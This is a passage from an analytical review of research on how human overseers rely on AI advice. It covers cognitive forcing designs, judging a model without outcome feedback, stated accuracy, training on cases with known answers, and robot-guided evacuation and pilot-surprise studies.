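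The order of advice did change how explanations affected trust. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw the advice first reported slightly less trust with an explanation than without one (3.09 and 3.25), while people who answered first reported slightly more (3.34 and 3.20). Reported trust is a poor basis for deciding whether to include explanations in each workflow, because it was only weakly related to how often people agreed with the AI (a correlation of 0.25).

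Answering before seeing the advice took longer, as it usually does. The whole session averaged 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.8 when the advice came first, a difference of about ten seconds for each of the 15 students. The paper also reports an average of seven seconds per task, which would total less than two minutes for all 15, so at least one of these figures must include or omit something the paper doesn't explain.

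### Asking a question about the AI's plan

Other forcing designs present the person with a specific question. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI systems that plan a piece of work before doing it. In one task, participants had to analyse a long set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and participants then judged whether the output was ready to use.

The study had 214 participants in four groups. One group answered short questions about the assumptions behind the plan before reviewing the draft. Another considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and the last did neither.

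The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task feel more demanding. Asking both kinds of question was no better and may have been worse. But participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. As with the meals, people's opinion of a forcing design was a poor guide to how well it worked.

The three designs in Buçinca's earlier experiment delayed the AI's advice or made people ask for it, and left them to decide what to think about in the meantime. None required people to consider why the AI might be wrong, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the experiment that way. Asking people about assumptions is a different kind of forcing, because it directs their attention to those assumptions.

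A plan for a writing task is open-ended, and a reader can judge whether it makes sense without knowing any hidden facts. A query about a radar track or an unusual medical scan may offer less to reason about. But many queries rest on an assumption the overseer could question, for example that a silent aircraft must be hostile.

Ghosh and her co-authors also discuss partial explanations, which leave out some of the AI's reasons so that people have to fill in the rest. They report that such designs reduced overreliance in earlier work. A partial explanation is shorter to read but takes longer to think through, so it isn't clear whether it saves time for an overseer in a hurry.

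### Avoiding the trade-off

*Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested three designs that compared how likely the person and the AI were to be right in each case. One displayed the two estimates, another used them to adapt the order of the steps, and the third used them to adapt the recommendation. Together, the designs reduced overreliance on the AI without making people reject more good advice, and joint performance improved.

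A 30-second wait slows people down whether the advice is good or bad. An estimate of whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right has an advantage because it steers people towards the AI in some cases and away from it in others. Such an estimate presumably requires a record of how the person has done on similar cases. An overseer who answers one query a year has hardly any record, and without outcome feedback nobody can tell which past answers were correct.

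Another approach is to break a complicated decision into smaller ones. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people worked through a decision in several visible steps instead of judging only the AI's final answer. The benefit depended on how well they handled the intermediate steps, and changing the workflow didn't significantly affect their trust in the AI. In an urgent decision, the extra steps could also make people run out of time.

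### Forcing designs and a one-minute deadline

A wait meant to make people think about an explanation can leave them too little time to check it. Suppose an overseer has 60 seconds and the explanation takes 40 seconds to check. The overseer can check it if the advice appears at once, but not after a 30-second wait, which leaves only 30 seconds.

A fixed wait makes sense only if the advice isn't ready yet. It would be harmless if the overseer had an hour to decide, but then they could take more time without being forced to.

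Asking for a first answer is more flexible, because people can answer quickly. In the alien clinic, it added 14 seconds on average when people were working against timers. If it added the same here, checking would finish after 54 seconds, which leaves almost no extra time for a slow reader. It would add less time if the system sent the bare facts immediately and the recommendation as soon as it had one, so that the overseer could form a view while waiting. It is less certain whether the first answer would then help or harm, given the results with the university students.

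Showing advice only on request adds just one click. But an overseer in a hurry may click straight away and see the advice before forming their own judgement. The meal experiment didn't test this, because its participants had no deadline.

Leaving out the recommendation takes no time itself, but the overseer then has to work out what the explanation implies, which was quick in the avocado task. An overseer who doesn't finish in time also has no recommendation to fall back on, so the design needs a safe default for unanswered queries. Someone would have to test this design with an AI that is sometimes wrong before anyone used it for serious decisions.

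Questions about a plan's assumptions may be the easiest to make time for, because an overseer can answer them before the system starts work. At the start of a shift, a missile crew could ask what their computer assumes about an aircraft that doesn't reply to an IFF challenge. They would then already have a reason to doubt its classification when they had only a minute to decide.

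## Deciding how far to trust a model without learning whether it was right

An overseer who has no time to check a recommendation must rely on how much they trust the system in general. People usually build that trust from a track record, but someone who never learns how earlier decisions turned out doesn't have one. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people instead go by how often the model agrees with them.

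### Three models with the same accuracy

Participants from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk read about someone who had been on a speed date and predicted whether that person wanted to see their date again. The facts came from real speed-dating events and included what the person looked for in a partner and how they had rated the date. Participants first predicted alone, then saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer, without ever learning which answers were right.

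Lu and Yin first ran a pilot study with 315 people to learn which predictions people felt sure about. They then picked 20 tasks on which at least 80% of participants gave the same answer. That answer was right on 14 tasks and wrong on six.

In experiment 1, 301 new participants each worked through the 20 tasks with one of three models, whose predictions Lu and Yin set by hand. The first model always gave the usual answer, so it was right on 14 of the 20 tasks, or 70%. They made the other two by reversing some of its predictions in pairs, one right and one wrong. Each pair reduced agreement with the usual answers by two tasks and left accuracy at 70%.

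| Pairs reversed | Right where most people are right (of 14) | Right where most people are wrong (of 6) | Right overall (of 20) | Agreement with the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 0 | 14 | 100% |
| Three | 11 | 3 | 14 | 70% |
| Six | 8 | 6 | 14 | 40% |

The model that agreed least was right on every task that most people got wrong, while the one that agreed most could not correct any of those mistakes.

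Everyone then did ten more tasks, this time ones that people tend to feel unsure about. All three models now made the same predictions, again with 70% accuracy, so any difference between the groups had to come from the first 20 tasks.

People relied more on a model that had agreed with them more often. When participants first disagreed with the model, those in the 100% group changed a larger share of their predictions than those in the 40% group, by 0.49 standard deviations (p = 0.004). If these shares follow a bell curve, a random member of the 100% group would have a higher share than a random member of the 40% group about 64% of the time. The share of all final answers that matched the model's was also 0.34 standard deviations higher in the 100% group (p = 0.037).

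Agreement made people rely on the model more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This reduced underreliance but increased overreliance, and it did not help people tell good advice from bad.

People who had seen the model agree with them more often also thought it was more accurate and competent, and said they better understood how it would help them, even though none of the models had explained anything. A questionnaire about how well overseers understand a system may partly measure how often the system agrees with them, which makes the questionnaire a poor test of an explanation.

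### When agreement misleads

Judging a model by agreement can be sensible. Lu and Yin point out that it works if people are nearly always right when they feel sure and the model does about equally well on different kinds of case. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the overseer is right with probability h and the system with probability m, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

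Agreement = h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m)

This gives the following rates of agreement with a mediocre system and a good one:

| Overseer's accuracy | System right 60% of the time | System right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 82% |
| 60% | 52% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

An expert overseer who is right 90% of the time will soon notice which system is better by how often each agrees with them. For an overseer who is right 60% of the time, the two agreement rates differ by only six points, and detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 1,000 earlier cases with each system. At 50%, agreement carries no information about which system is better. The method works worst when the system knows much more than the overseer, which is also when its advice could help most.

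If an overseer and a system make the same mistakes, ranking systems by how often they agree with the overseer can put the worse one first. Suppose an overseer has judged 100 cases and got 80 right. System A, trained on the decisions of similar people, gives the overseer's answer every time, so it is also right on 80. System B is right on 78 of the cases the overseer got right and 17 of the other 20, so it agrees with the overseer less often but is right on 95.

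| System | Right (of 100) | Agrees with the overseer (of 100) | Accuracy the overseer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 100 | 100% |
| B | 95 | 81 | 81% |

B was right in 17 of its 19 disagreements with the overseer, but an overseer who takes their own answers as correct will think that B is wrong about one time in five and that A never errs. A perfect system would seem no better than B, because it would agree with the overseer on only 80 cases and so look 80% accurate. Without feedback, this overseer will trust A, which shares their errors, over B, which could correct them.

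Agreement can also change how people see themselves. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment, separate from the one with veterinary radiologists, in which people predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. The analysis covers 493 people, each of whom judged 15 cases with a model's help and then 15 more. Ten of the first 15 were hard cases on which two real models of equal overall accuracy disagreed. By switching between the models, the researchers made the advice match a participant's answer on nine, five or one of the ten. Half of the participants learned the true outcome after each of the first 15 cases.

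Without feedback, people whose model agreed with them on five hard cases rated their confidence in their own ability 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than people whose model agreed on one. Agreement on nine cases may have added a little more. With feedback, agreement had no detectable effect on confidence. People were right on only 45% of the hard cases, so they had little reason for the extra confidence. The pathologists who felt surer when the AI came close to their own mistaken estimate also had little reason to.

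Agreement affected reliance much less in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment than in Lu and Yin's. Without feedback, participants relied on the model somewhat more when they had agreed with it five times rather than once, but agreeing nine times did not clearly increase reliance further. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that Fogliato and colleagues used cases that people found hard, where agreement is weaker evidence about the model. They also told all participants that the model's probabilities were well calibrated, which gave them some information about its quality from the start.

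Money may not be an effective way to imitate high stakes. Some participants earned twice as much for one type of correct prediction as for the other, and this had no detectable effect on what they predicted.

### Disagreement on cases where people feel sure

An overseer may feel sure about some cases and unsure about others. In experiment 3, with 402 participants, Lu and Yin tried to keep the level of agreement between participants and the model constant while varying how sure participants felt on the tasks where the model agreed with them and on those where it disagreed.

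People who had mostly agreed with the model on tasks they felt sure about relied on it about 0.28 standard deviations less when it contradicted them on other such tasks. But when people had mostly agreed with it on tasks they felt unsure about, a contradiction on something they felt sure of had no detectable effect on their reliance. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts what they do know. An overseer facing an unfamiliar case could easily be in that position.

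This result is less secure than experiment 1's. Agreement still differed between the groups, so Lu and Yin left out the participants who had agreed with the model most often, nearly a quarter of the total. Dropping people because of how they answered can reintroduce the differences between groups that random assignment is meant to remove.

### Stating the accuracy

In Lu and Yin's experiment 2, 466 people completed 20 tasks, were told how accurate the model had been on them, and then completed the last ten. The stated accuracy was either 50% or 80%, and the model had agreed with the usual answer on either 50% or 80% of the tasks. People relied more on the model when its stated accuracy was higher, by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations depending on the measure. Agreement no longer had a significant overall effect.

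Among people who heard that the model was 80% accurate, those whose model had agreed with them more often relied on it slightly less, though this could be chance (p = 0.17). Lu and Yin suggest that people whose model had agreed with them less often had begun to doubt themselves, and simple arithmetic would justify that doubt. A model that is right on 16 of 20 tasks has made four mistakes. If you disagreed with it ten times, one of you was wrong each time, so at least six of the mistakes were yours, whereas with only four disagreements you may have made none.

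The stated figure may not have removed the effect of agreement completely. The two levels of agreement were 30 points apart, compared with 60 between the extremes in experiment 1, so any effect would probably have been smaller and harder to detect. People who heard the 80% figure still rated the more agreeable model as more competent and reliable.

People who aren't told how accurate an AI is form their own estimate, which tends to be too high for poor systems. In the lie-detection experiment in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants without this information overestimated the accuracy of the low- and medium-quality AIs and judged the high-quality one about right. The higher they thought the accuracy was, the more readily they switched to the AI's answer.

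A false accuracy figure also affects how often people agree with a model. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people agreed more with a model that was right 60% of the time if they were told it was right 90% of the time, and less with a 90% model if they were told 60%. Whichever figure they heard, they agreed more often with the better model. The researchers take this as a sign that people can recognise a model's quality. But as the formula above shows, anyone whose own judgments are better than chance will agree more often with a better model, so some of the difference would appear even if nobody had noticed how accurate the model was.

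A single overall figure says nothing about the case at hand. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared it with more specific information. Their 272 participants guessed whether people earned more than $80,000 a year, most of them with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time:

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Recommendation only | 79.0% |
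| Recommendation, with overall accuracy stated at the start | 79.6% |
| Recommendation, with the AI's confidence in each case | 82.5% |
| Recommendation, with overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI. The overall accuracy figure probably added so little because everyone learned after each decision whether they had been right, so they could work out the AI's accuracy themselves. Lu and Yin's participants had no evidence other than the figure.

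The specific confidence figures helped only when they were accurate. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's wrong recommendations so that half had a suitably low figure and half a misleadingly high one. Compared with showing the recommendation alone, adding a low figure multiplied the odds that people accepted a wrong recommendation by about 0.6, and adding a high one multiplied them by about 2.8. People seem to have used the figure in place of their own judgement, which is risky if a system is confidently wrong, as Patriot was.

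### Outcome feedback against explanations

An explanation might replace a missing track record. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared the two, again using speed dating. In two experiments with 800 and 711 people, participants estimated the chance that a couple would want a second date, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Some saw a bar chart of the facts that most influenced the AI's estimates in general, some saw a chart of the facts that influenced its estimate for that couple, and others saw neither. After each final estimate, half of each group learned what the couple had decided.

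Feedback increased the weight people gave to the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts increased it by between 0.09 and 0.15, and only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant.

It did less for accuracy. The next table shows how much the AI's advice reduced people's average error:

| Explanation | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 18.5% |
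| Facts that matter in general | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| Facts that mattered in this case | 15.8% | 21.4% |

The benefit of feedback was significant in the first experiment but not in the second. Neither chart had a significant effect on accuracy in either experiment.

Ahn and colleagues varied both feedback and explanations, so their results are also evidence on whether missing feedback changes which explanation works best. The three rows come in the same order with and without feedback, as they would in a level shift, and the researchers found no interaction between feedback and explanation. But the explanations differed so little that their order could be due to chance. An explanation that exposed the AI's mistakes might depend more on feedback, or less.

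Feedback can also reduce reliance, as it did among Fogliato's participants. In the group whose model had agreed with them least, people who had received feedback gave the same answer as the model in 66% of the later cases, compared with 76% for people who had received none. This is consistent with Ahn's finding if feedback moves people towards the level of reliance that the system's accuracy justifies. Ahn's AI was more accurate than the participants on average. In Fogliato's rearrest experiment, a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the model was right on only about half of the hard cases, and people with feedback could see this.

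Feedback on a single case can also mislead people. Ahn and colleagues found that people relied less on the AI's next piece of advice after its advice had made their estimate worse, even though the AI was better on average. This happened only among people who got feedback, since the others couldn't know that the advice had hurt their estimate.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that people without feedback still have a few clues, such as when an AI contradicts itself or something they know for certain. An explanation gives an overseer more statements to check for such contradictions. Lu and Yin recommend explaining the model's reasons when it disagrees with people who feel sure of their answer. In the example above, that would help the overseer most with system B, whose disagreements are nearly always worth heeding.

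### Three kinds of missing feedback

"No feedback" can mean that an overseer lacks any of these:

- The result of the current case, which would show whether this decision was right.
- The results of earlier cases, which would show how often the system and the overseer have been right before.
- A stated accuracy, measured by someone else on other cases.

They don't always go missing together:

| | Result of the current case | Results of earlier cases | Stated accuracy |
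|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Yin, experiments 1 and 3 | Never | No | No |
| Lu and Yin, experiment 2 | Never | No | Yes |
| Fogliato and colleagues, feedback group, last 15 cases | Never | Yes | No, only that the model was well calibrated |
| Behzad and colleagues | After deciding | Yes | In two of the four groups with an AI |
| Patriot crew in Kuwait | After deciding | Few, if any | No |

The fifth condition, no outcome feedback, makes a decision harder because the overseer could not learn from the results of earlier cases. The result of the current case always comes too late to help with that case, and could only help an overseer who will face another query.

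A real overseer will usually lack those results too. Queries are rare, and the decision itself can hide the outcome. An overseer who refuses to let a system act may never learn whether the action was safe, just as the loan officer may never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. An overseer who approves a harmful action is much more likely to hear about it. Even an overseer who gets some feedback may therefore see mostly mistaken approvals.

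A system's accuracy is the easiest missing information to give users, because developers can test the system before anyone relies on it. Patriot's testers had evidence of its accuracy, but the operators' training left it out.

The accuracy figure has to describe the cases that the system refers to an overseer. Suppose a system is right on 950 of 1,000 cases, but it refers 20 of the 1,000 to an overseer and its recommendation is right on only 11 of those. An overseer who hears "95% accurate" will trust those recommendations far too much, because only 55% of them are right.

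### Training on cases with known answers

Training cases could supply both the earlier results and an estimate of the system's accuracy. They can also show overseers how often their own judgments are right. The formula then gives the system's accuracy from that number and how often the overseers agree with the system, provided that their mistakes are independent of the system's. Lu and Yin likewise recommend letting people practise on historical data and telling them how they did.

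The evidence is mixed on whether feedback teaches people how far to trust a model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people who saw the right answers adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy within a few rounds. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) learned more slowly. After feedback on 16 sets of problems, they still rated AIs as more accurate than people who had performed about equally well, and the feedback did little to correct their view of their own performance.

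In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried a more demanding exercise with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Between two batches of ten reviews, most participants "debugged" the AI's work on eight others. They corrected the highlighted words that the AI gave as its explanation, judged whether its answer was right, and then saw the correct result. The exercise was meant to teach them that both the advice and the explanations could be wrong.

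The exercise did not make people better at estimating the AI's accuracy. On average, participants thought the AI got fewer than six reviews right in each batch, but it got eight right. Those who did the exercise switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements afterwards, down from 34%, and their own accuracy fell from 67% to 63%.

The exercise may not have caused this drop. When He and colleagues compared the changes in reliance across all the groups, including the one that skipped the exercise, they found no significant difference. Sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, so people may have been tired.

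The exercise also gave people a misleading sample. The AI was right on only four of the eight training reviews, because the researchers wanted to encourage a critical attitude without revealing its real accuracy. Any set of cases with known answers gives people an impression of the AI's accuracy, whether or not the trainers intend it to. The system's mistakes should be about as frequent in an overseer's training set as in real queries, and of the same kinds.

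The set of cases used to measure a system's accuracy should also be large. If a system is right 70% of the time, it could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90% on 20 training cases. A trainer could let overseers practise on a few cases and tell them the system's accuracy on a much larger test.

Trainers need to check what overseers do after training, as well as what they believe. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), feedback can leave people's beliefs about an AI unchanged, change them too little, or change them without affecting how much people rely on it. A questionnaire at the end of training would miss the last of these.

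Finally, testing requires cases whose correct answers are known. Past cases can provide these only if the outcome eventually became clear. If the system is more accurate than any available expert, an expert's verdict can't stand in for the correct answer, because scoring the system against that verdict would again measure only agreement.

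## The first decision compared with the fiftieth

An overseer who has trained on past cases still faces the real query in isolation, perhaps months later. But most experiments so far have measured how people did on average over a long series of cases. That average is a good guide to a single decision only if people treat the first case much as they treat the fiftieth. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) suspected in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that people treat the two differently, and that long series might cause some of the overreliance researchers keep finding.

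### Series of 20 to 50 cases

Zhang and colleagues listed seven studies that had found overreliance, with the number of cases each participant had to judge:

| Task | Cases per participant |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 50 (two studies) |
| Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend | 20, 32 and 40 (three studies) |
| Assessing the risk of a loan | 40 |
| Predicting the forest cover of a piece of land | 32 |
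| Judging the nutrition of meals | 26 |
| Answering law school admission questions | 20 |
| Detecting deception | 20 |
| Working out someone's profession | 20 |

The 26 meals are from Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on cognitive forcing. Series this long are tiring, and people may become complacent, checking the AI less and less because it usually seems right. An overseer who gets one query a year can't become complacent in this way.

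The list contains only studies that found overreliance, so it can't show whether this happens. If a study with five cases had found just as much overreliance, that would count against the suspicion.

### Fifty biographies

Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment. The 47 participants in the analysis read 50 short biographies taken from the internet and chose each person's occupation from five options. A simple model's prediction appeared above each biography, so participants saw the advice first. About half of them also saw the words that had influenced the model highlighted.

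The 50 biographies came in ten blocks of five, and the model was wrong on one biography in each block. Both the blocks and the biographies within them were in random order, so later biographies were no harder on average. This let the researchers measure overreliance at ten points in the series.

Some participants worked through all 50 biographies in one session. The others did one block at a time. After each block, they had to wait at least an hour for a WhatsApp message with the link to the next one, which they could open whenever they chose. If long sessions cause overreliance, the second group should have shown less of it.

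The next table gives overreliance in each group, calculated from the regression that Zhang and colleagues published:

| Group | First block | Last block | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session, no explanation | 47% | 60% | 53% |
| One session, explanation | 47% | 60% | 54% |
| Ten sessions, no explanation | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| Ten sessions, explanation | 58% | 71% | 64% |

In three of the four groups, people accepted more wrong predictions as the series went on. For people who did everything in one session, the average acceptance rate was about seven points higher than the rate in the first block. The average would therefore overestimate how often people accept a wrong prediction at the start.

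People also got faster. In the single session without explanations, the time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people were putting in less effort, but people also speed up when they get better at a task.

They also had some reason to trust the model more. By a rough calculation from the regressions, people in this group accepted about 78% of the model's right predictions in the first block and 87% in the last. Their accuracy rose by about five points, assuming everyone who rejected a wrong prediction found the right occupation. The paper mentions no feedback after each answer, but a biography often reveals the person's occupation, so participants could probably see that the model was usually right.

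As in the alien clinic, this result depends on the AI being right most of the time. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by about two points.

### Why short sessions made no clear difference

Splitting the series into ten sessions did not reduce overreliance. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between one session and ten when they compared each person's overall rate of overreliance (p = 0.21). But in their regression, people with ten sessions overrelied significantly more (p < 0.001).

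The overall rates are a better guide than the regression. Each group had only about a dozen people, and the regression treats their average results in ten blocks as if they came from ten separate sets of people. This makes a difference between groups look more certain than it is. It is less of a problem for the rise over the series, which compares people with themselves.

The small groups also make the odd result in the table hard to interpret. Only the people who had ten sessions and no explanations overrelied less as they went on. This could mean that breaks help people stay alert unless an explanation reassures them, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the data are noisy. With a dozen people in a group, one person's answer changes a block's result by about eight percentage points.

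Zhang and colleagues also doubt that their short sessions were less tiring than the long one. In their final comments, participants complained about the number of sessions. Ten messages, each asking for five more answers, may be as tedious as one long sitting. So the experiment leaves open whether overreliance rises because long series tire people or because people come to trust an AI over time, even when the cases are spread out. Zhang and colleagues call for a larger study with a less tiring way of spreading out the cases.

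Even the first block only approximates a single-shot decision. The wrong prediction could come anywhere in the block, so people saw it, on average, on their third biography. They also knew that dozens more biographies were coming, which gave them a reason not to spend long on any one.

### A robot in a smoke-filled hallway

Some researchers have tested single decisions that people did not expect. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire for volunteers, mostly students, who thought they were there to follow a robot to a conference room, fill in a survey and read a magazine article. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes what happened next.

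A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. It led some volunteers into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. While each volunteer read behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through, marked with exit signs, was in another direction.

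All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it make a mistake a few minutes earlier. Since that half was only 13 people, the true rate of following it among people who have seen such a mistake could be as low as 75%.

The team then tried worse failures on other volunteers, bringing the total to 42. For some, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told them it had broken down, but they still followed it when the alarm went off. For six others, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. According to Gizmodo, two squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers came to get them, and two left by the emergency exit. Robinette told R&D World that only three of the 42 used the marked exit.

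Following the robot was not always a mistake. In the main experiment it led people to a real exit, and the smoke was in the hallway they had come through. A guide robot might have information about where the fire is. The clearest case of wrong advice was the dark room. Two of six people (33%) accepted the advice completely, but with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The paper, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, calls the findings "preliminary evidence".

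A larger experiment suggests that the high rate of following was not due to chance. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during a study with 112 people. A robot offered to lead them to a further, less familiar exit, and about 95% followed it.

### The same decision on a screen

People stop following a robot much more readily when the emergency is on a screen than in person. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), crowdworkers moved through a simulated office and then had 30 seconds to escape from a fire, with a countdown in view. During the fire, 71% followed the robot if it had earlier led them straight to a meeting room, but only 24% did if it had taken them on a detour.

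The same three researchers also used simulated mazes in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017). A robot that guided people badly reduced the trust they reported by 53%. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a smaller drop in another on-screen evacuation, where a mistake reduced the share of people who followed the robot from 75% to 60%.

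The researchers who staged the fire think the robot may have become an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. Fear may also have contributed, since Wagner cites evidence that people decide differently when they believe they are in danger. Volunteers who suspected a test may have obeyed the robot because it belonged to the experimenters. The two settings differed in too many ways to show which of these mattered. Confusion about the robot's signals is a less likely reason, because Wagner reports that people understood its gestures about equally well on a screen and in person.

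Wagner argues that researchers cannot assume that laboratory results will hold in a real emergency. He says his group's attempts to confirm its on-screen results with physical robots have had mixed success. This is a problem for testing deference queries, because the cheap and safe way to test them is on a screen. The on-screen results suggest that people will abandon a system after one visible mistake, but people in the hallway followed it anyway. An overseer at a console also looks at a screen, but knows that the danger is real.

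### Explanations in a single emergency decision

None of the physical evacuations compared different explanations, but an on-screen one did. In Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues' *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), everyone first followed a robot that made a pointless figure of eight around some cubicles. When the emergency began, a simulated crowd ran one way and the robot pointed the other way. A countdown showed how long was left. The robot displayed one of four messages to about 60 people each:

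| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| A request to follow it | 22% |
| The same request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The last message persuaded twice as many people as the plain request, a statistically significant difference. The empty reason, "because I am a robot", was not significantly better than no message. The group with no message came from an earlier experiment, so comparisons with it are less reliable than comparisons among the other four groups.

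The two exits were equally far away, so the most persuasive reason was not a good reason to prefer the robot's exit. People had no time to find this out, and following the robot did them no harm. The experiment shows that a relevant reason makes people more likely to comply, but it can't show whether a reason helps them tell good advice from bad. Testing that would require the robot to lead some people to a blocked exit.

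*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* also tested a reason of this kind. After the robot had made a detour, significantly more people followed it in the emergency if it then displayed "This exit is closer", although the exit was about as far away as the marked one. An apology or a promise to do better also worked during the emergency, but neither clearly helped when displayed right after the detour. An empty speech bubble did not clearly help either, so the messages did more than draw attention to the robot.

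These messages probably have a smaller effect in practice. Robinette and colleagues excluded people who couldn't later identify the message they had seen, but this check couldn't apply to groups that saw no message. The study therefore compared people who had paid attention with people in general. In a real emergency, some overseers will overlook the explanation.

Nayyar, Zoloty and their co-authors also compared a 14-word message with a 64-word one that described the emergency and how the robot knew its way around. The long message persuaded no more people than the short one (39% and 42%), but it added about seven and a half seconds to an evacuation that usually took about half a minute. The evidence for the delay is weaker than the paper's p-value of 0.004 suggests, because the test result printed beside it corresponds to about 0.05.

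This experiment comes as close as any of these to testing explanations under the conditions of a deference query. Each person made one unexpected decision under a deadline. The short reason seems better here, because the long one took more time and brought no benefit. But nobody gave the same two messages to people who had plenty of time, so we don't know whether the deadline affected which one worked better. The team planned to repeat the work with physical robots in the summer of 2020 but postponed it because of the pandemic.

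### The first failure of a reliable aid

People who have used a reliable aid for a long time may handle its first error worse than later ones, because until then they have had no reason to check. Human-factors researchers call this the first-failure effect. If it is strong, an experiment in which the aid is wrong in one of every five cases will overestimate how well people catch a trusted system's first error.

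The experiments described here give the idea mixed support. In the on-screen evacuations, most people followed the robot until they had seen it make a mistake, and many fewer did so afterwards. Ahn and colleagues also found that people relied less on an AI's next piece of advice after its advice had made their estimate worse. But the people in the smoke-filled hallway followed the robot whether or not they had seen it fail, and most of Zhang's participants accepted more wrong predictions later in the series, although the first-failure effect should have led them to accept fewer. None of these experiments is a strict test of the idea, because that would require a long run without errors before the first one.

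Zhang's results probably differ from the on-screen evacuations because people can learn from a failure only if they notice it. Anyone can see that a robot is going in circles, but someone who accepts a wrong occupation and never hears about it has no reason to become more careful. Likewise, an overseer who gets no outcome feedback is no more wary of a system after several failures than before the first.

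### Pilots who know what is coming

Experience of a task doesn't necessarily prepare someone for a surprise. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested airline pilots in a flight simulator on emergencies that pilots regularly rehearse, such as a stall or an engine failure at take-off. The pilots responded correctly and in similar ways when the emergencies came in the familiar form used in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same kinds of emergency came unexpectedly.

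A pilot can know exactly what to do about a stall and still respond badly to one that comes without warning. In a training session, the pilot already knows that something is about to go wrong, and often what it will be, but in flight the pilot has to recognise the problem first. The US Federal Aviation Administration funded a review of the research on this difficulty, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022).

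Like pilots in training, participants in an experiment on AI advice know that the next case is coming, what it will look like and what they will have to decide. If the researchers have warned them that the AI makes mistakes, they also know what to look for. But an overseer may be doing something else when a query arrives, and must use part of the available minute to understand what it is about.

This also limits how much training can help an overseer. Practice cases that always arrive in the same form and at an expected time may prepare people only for cases like those. The Patriot crews in Kuwait, for example, had never practised spotting a false alarm.

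### Complacency and surprise

Results from long series and from unexpected events seem to point in opposite directions. If repetition makes people complacent, the average over a series overstates how often someone would accept bad advice on a single query. But the average could also overstate how well that person would do, if surprise and lack of practice make the decision harder.

Both can be true, because they affect different steps. Complacency makes people less likely to check the advice, as may happen to someone who approves an AI agent's actions all day. Surprise and lack of practice make a check less likely to succeed. If people who don't check always accept the advice, then

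Share of mistakes caught = share of people who check × share of checks that expose the mistake

In this invented example, people check much more often on their first decision, but they are only half as good at it:

| Decision | People who check | Checks that expose the mistake | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Fiftieth | 50% | 80% | 40% |

Overreliance is almost the same in both rows, at 64% and 60%, but position in the series still matters. People making their first decision need help with checking, while those making their fiftieth need a reason to check at all.

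This affects the choice of explanation. Suppose that one explanation begins with a prompt to check, which raises the share of people who do so to 95% in both rows. Another takes people through the check step by step. It raises the share of checks that succeed to 80% on the first decision and 90% on the fiftieth. The shares of mistakes caught are then:

| Explanation | First decision | Fiftieth decision |
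|---|---|---|
| Prompt to check | 38% | 76% |
| Step-by-step check | 72% | 45% |

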